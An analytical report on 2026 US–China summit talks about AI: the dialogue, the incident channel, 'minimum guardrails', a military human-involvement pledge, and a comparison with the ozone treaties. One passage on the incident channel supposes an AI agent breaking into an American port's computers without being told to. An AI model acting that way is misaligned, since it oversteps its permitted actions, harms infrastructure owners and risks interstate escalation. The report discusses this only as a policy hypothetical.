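Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that their governments would talk regularly about AI and warn each other of serious incidents. Nothing they announced would stop DeepSeek or OpenAI from training or releasing a model, and American and Chinese negotiators have not yet reached the question of how to verify a limit on AI training.

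### Beijing and Washington

Trump's trip to Beijing in mid-May was the first by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts on goods that neither side considers sensitive. That limit seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls out of the bargaining, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The leaders discussed AI guardrails, a loose term for rules and safeguards, but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

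Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). At the White House later that day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two statements are closer than they sound, because Xi did not name a rule for doing so.

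Two days later both governments published results. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. This result was firmer than that of the previous attempt, in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva but held no second round before the Biden administration left office.

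The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue also covers today's models. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new name, but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the third meeting to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

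Trump and Xi then talked for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's account of this conversation. He told NBC News that both leaders thought it good to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. Asked what that level was, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails, which is more than Trump's account supports.

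Trump also told Fox News that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. But before seeing Xi, he had told the APEC gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI (News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026)). The two positions are consistent if he would accept modest national rules, or an understanding with China, but not an international regulator. Trump, whose party had just lost the midterm elections, also said he would not veto reasonable safeguards passed by Congress.

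The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is shorter. It reports Xi's call for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention guardrails, model testing or military AI. The status of each result therefore depends on which side reported it.

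| Result | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | White House, September | Foreign ministry, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House, September | Foreign ministry, September |
| Exchange on testing before release | Bessent expected it, 10 November | Not in Xinhua's report on Shenzhen |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, 19 November | Not in Xinhua's report |
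| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Not in Xinhua's report |

Bessent described the military agreement to CNBC the day after the meeting and called it one of the trip's main achievements. He said both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that no "major" military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne). The second wording would not cover a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish. Even in a major operation, an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds would arguably count as "involved".

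Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their official accounts. Bessent may still be right about Shenzhen despite Xinhua's silence, because official summaries leave things out. But until Beijing confirms the agreement, nobody can hold China to a particular version of it. The agreement would also have no effect on what AI companies may train.

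It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Both governments had scheduled it, and Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. The leaders talked about AI, but they also had to cover tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan in the same hour, which left little time to compare ways of testing models. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a separate session of officials or experts.

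### What they left out

The published results include no limits on training or releasing models, no inspections and no payments to either side. The researchers' draft treaties contain some or all of these measures, but the talks did not come close to adopting any of them.

The United States did not relax its chip controls either. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. When asked about chips afterwards, Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" and said remote access had been curtailed.

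A year of unusually friendly summits therefore brought China no relief from the controls. The talks could still make an agreement more likely by teaching officials more about the dangers of AI. Those officials might then expect their country to benefit more from its own restraint, which is one reason to join an agreement. But the timing of the rule can only have weakened any belief in Beijing that accepting a limit would bring relief.

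### Beijing's aims and fears

Xi called for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen, and his government's advisory safety framework covers the risk of losing it. Chinese officials are more immediately worried about cyberattacks, and that worry grew after Anthropic announced Mythos. Any government without access to the preview version had reason to fear attacks made with a tool it could not use to fix its own systems.

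China also wants a say in the rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and that autumn Xi promoted the idea of a global AI body at the APEC summit in South Korea (Stan 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). China says the organisation would coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. The export proposal of October 2026 would give members easier access to Chinese technology.

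This reverses China's position in the ozone talks. In 1989 and 1990 it was an outsider bargaining for better terms in a treaty others had written. In an organisation of its own, it would write the first draft and offer technology to countries that joined. But China has not said members would have to accept any limit on their models. Without the United States, the organisation also could not bind the leading developers, so at most it could advance common limits by helping other countries agree on standards first.

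China used its year as host of APEC to promote cooperation on AI more widely. In July, APEC ministers meeting in Chengdu adopted a statement on AI with a framework for regional cooperation. In November, Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings, told reporters that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI but gave no details.

Beijing also complains that American export controls on chips hold its companies back, and it could use safety talks to press for relief. The published accounts of the three meetings do not show it offering any specific restraint in return.

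### Washington's aims and fears

The American government mainly wants to stay ahead. Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and he said he was resisting new guardrails to preserve American leadership. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks.

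Each government therefore fears attacks that use the other country's models. This is in principle a good subject for cooperation, but each side's obvious defence is to build a stronger model, which gives the other more to fear. An agreement on testing would help only if it led both governments to hold back models that failed, and neither has suggested doing so.

The administration has also ruled out some outcomes of the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control". That position would rule out an international regulator like the one Belfield proposes. It might still allow a private understanding between the two governments, or matching national rules, but an understanding without inspectors would leave each side relying on the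 other's word.

Bessent gave the dialogue a more modest purpose, to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The incident channel could serve that purpose without any limit on AI.

### Is the channel worth having?

If an AI agent running in a Chinese data centre broke into an American port's computers without being told to, American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese military and retaliate. Beijing could use the channel to say that the break-in was an accident and to help shut the agent down. The Americans would still have to decide whether to believe it, but they would have more information than the traces left in the port's computers.

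The case for the channel is that people handle a crisis better if they already know whom to call. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, makes this case in its title. It was written as the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could help the relationship stay stable for longer. After the May meeting, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) had already called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

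Others expected less from the summits. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure how much the consultation channels announced in May would achieve. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said what kind of incident would call for a warning under the September agreement, or what the warning would have to contain.

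AI companies have small failures all the time, so it matters which incidents count. The United States and the Soviet Union had a clearer arrangement for nuclear accidents. Their 1963 hotline was only a means of communication, but in 1971 they also agreed to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Before the September summit, American officials had proposed a similar alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The published results do not define incidents this way, so each government can decide for itself that an embarrassing incident does not count.

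A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often withdrawn such contacts when relations are bad, which is when they would be most useful. The September agreement to strengthen communication between the two militaries may help, but only a real incident would test it.

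On balance the channel seems worth having, because it requires almost nothing and could prevent a dangerous mistake. But it is fair to call it empty as a way to bring Chinese developers under common limits, since a government can report every incident promptly and still let its companies train whatever they like.

### The ozone talks at the same stage

The ozone talks also began with an agreement to cooperate that required no cuts in chemical production. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed its members to research, monitoring and the exchange of information. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most aerosol uses of CFCs, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side favoured a rule close to what it was already doing, and they could not agree.

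| | Vienna Convention, 1985 | US–China talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed treaty | Statements by the two governments |
| Shared information | Research, monitoring and data on chemicals | Risks, incidents and possibly testing methods |
| Required cuts or limits | None | None |
| Route to binding limits | Procedure for adding protocols | None |
| Next step | Further negotiations on CFCs, aiming at 1987 | Further dialogue |

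The governments in Vienna knew their treaty was unfinished, so they also passed a resolution to keep negotiating on CFCs and aim to adopt a protocol in 1987. The report of the ozone hole appeared two months later, and they signed the Montreal Protocol thirty months after Vienna. The AI dialogue has no procedure or date for agreeing on limits.

China joined the Vienna Convention, which set no binding limits on CFCs, in September 1989, while still refusing to join the Montreal Protocol. It accepted the Protocol's binding limits only in 1991, after the other members had created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. China's willingness to talk about AI risks is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits without something in return.

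The American position is less favourable to common limits than it was in 1985. By then the US government had banned most CFC aerosols and was pressing other countries to follow, but Trump has resisted binding rules on AI even at home. American companies may be moving faster than their government. OpenAI proposed limits among developers eleven days after Shenzhen, whereas DuPont took about eighteen months after the Vienna Convention to support international regulation.

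The Vienna Convention is also an optimistic precedent, because many talks that begin this way lead to much less. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and added binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Those targets did not apply to China or other developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

Even thirty months would be a long time in AI. Counted from the September summit, it would put the first limits in March 2029. Mozilla's estimate is that the length of task leading closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so by then it would have grown by a factor of

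2^(30 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 44

if the trend continued. Negotiators who began with today's models in mind would be writing rules for very different ones.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Trade is their most pressing business, since they still have to settle the tariff cuts and their truce expires on 10 January 2027. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the meeting is unlikely to produce a common limit. The two governments could still use it to define an incident, confirm the military agreement in writing or set a date for the next exchange on testing.
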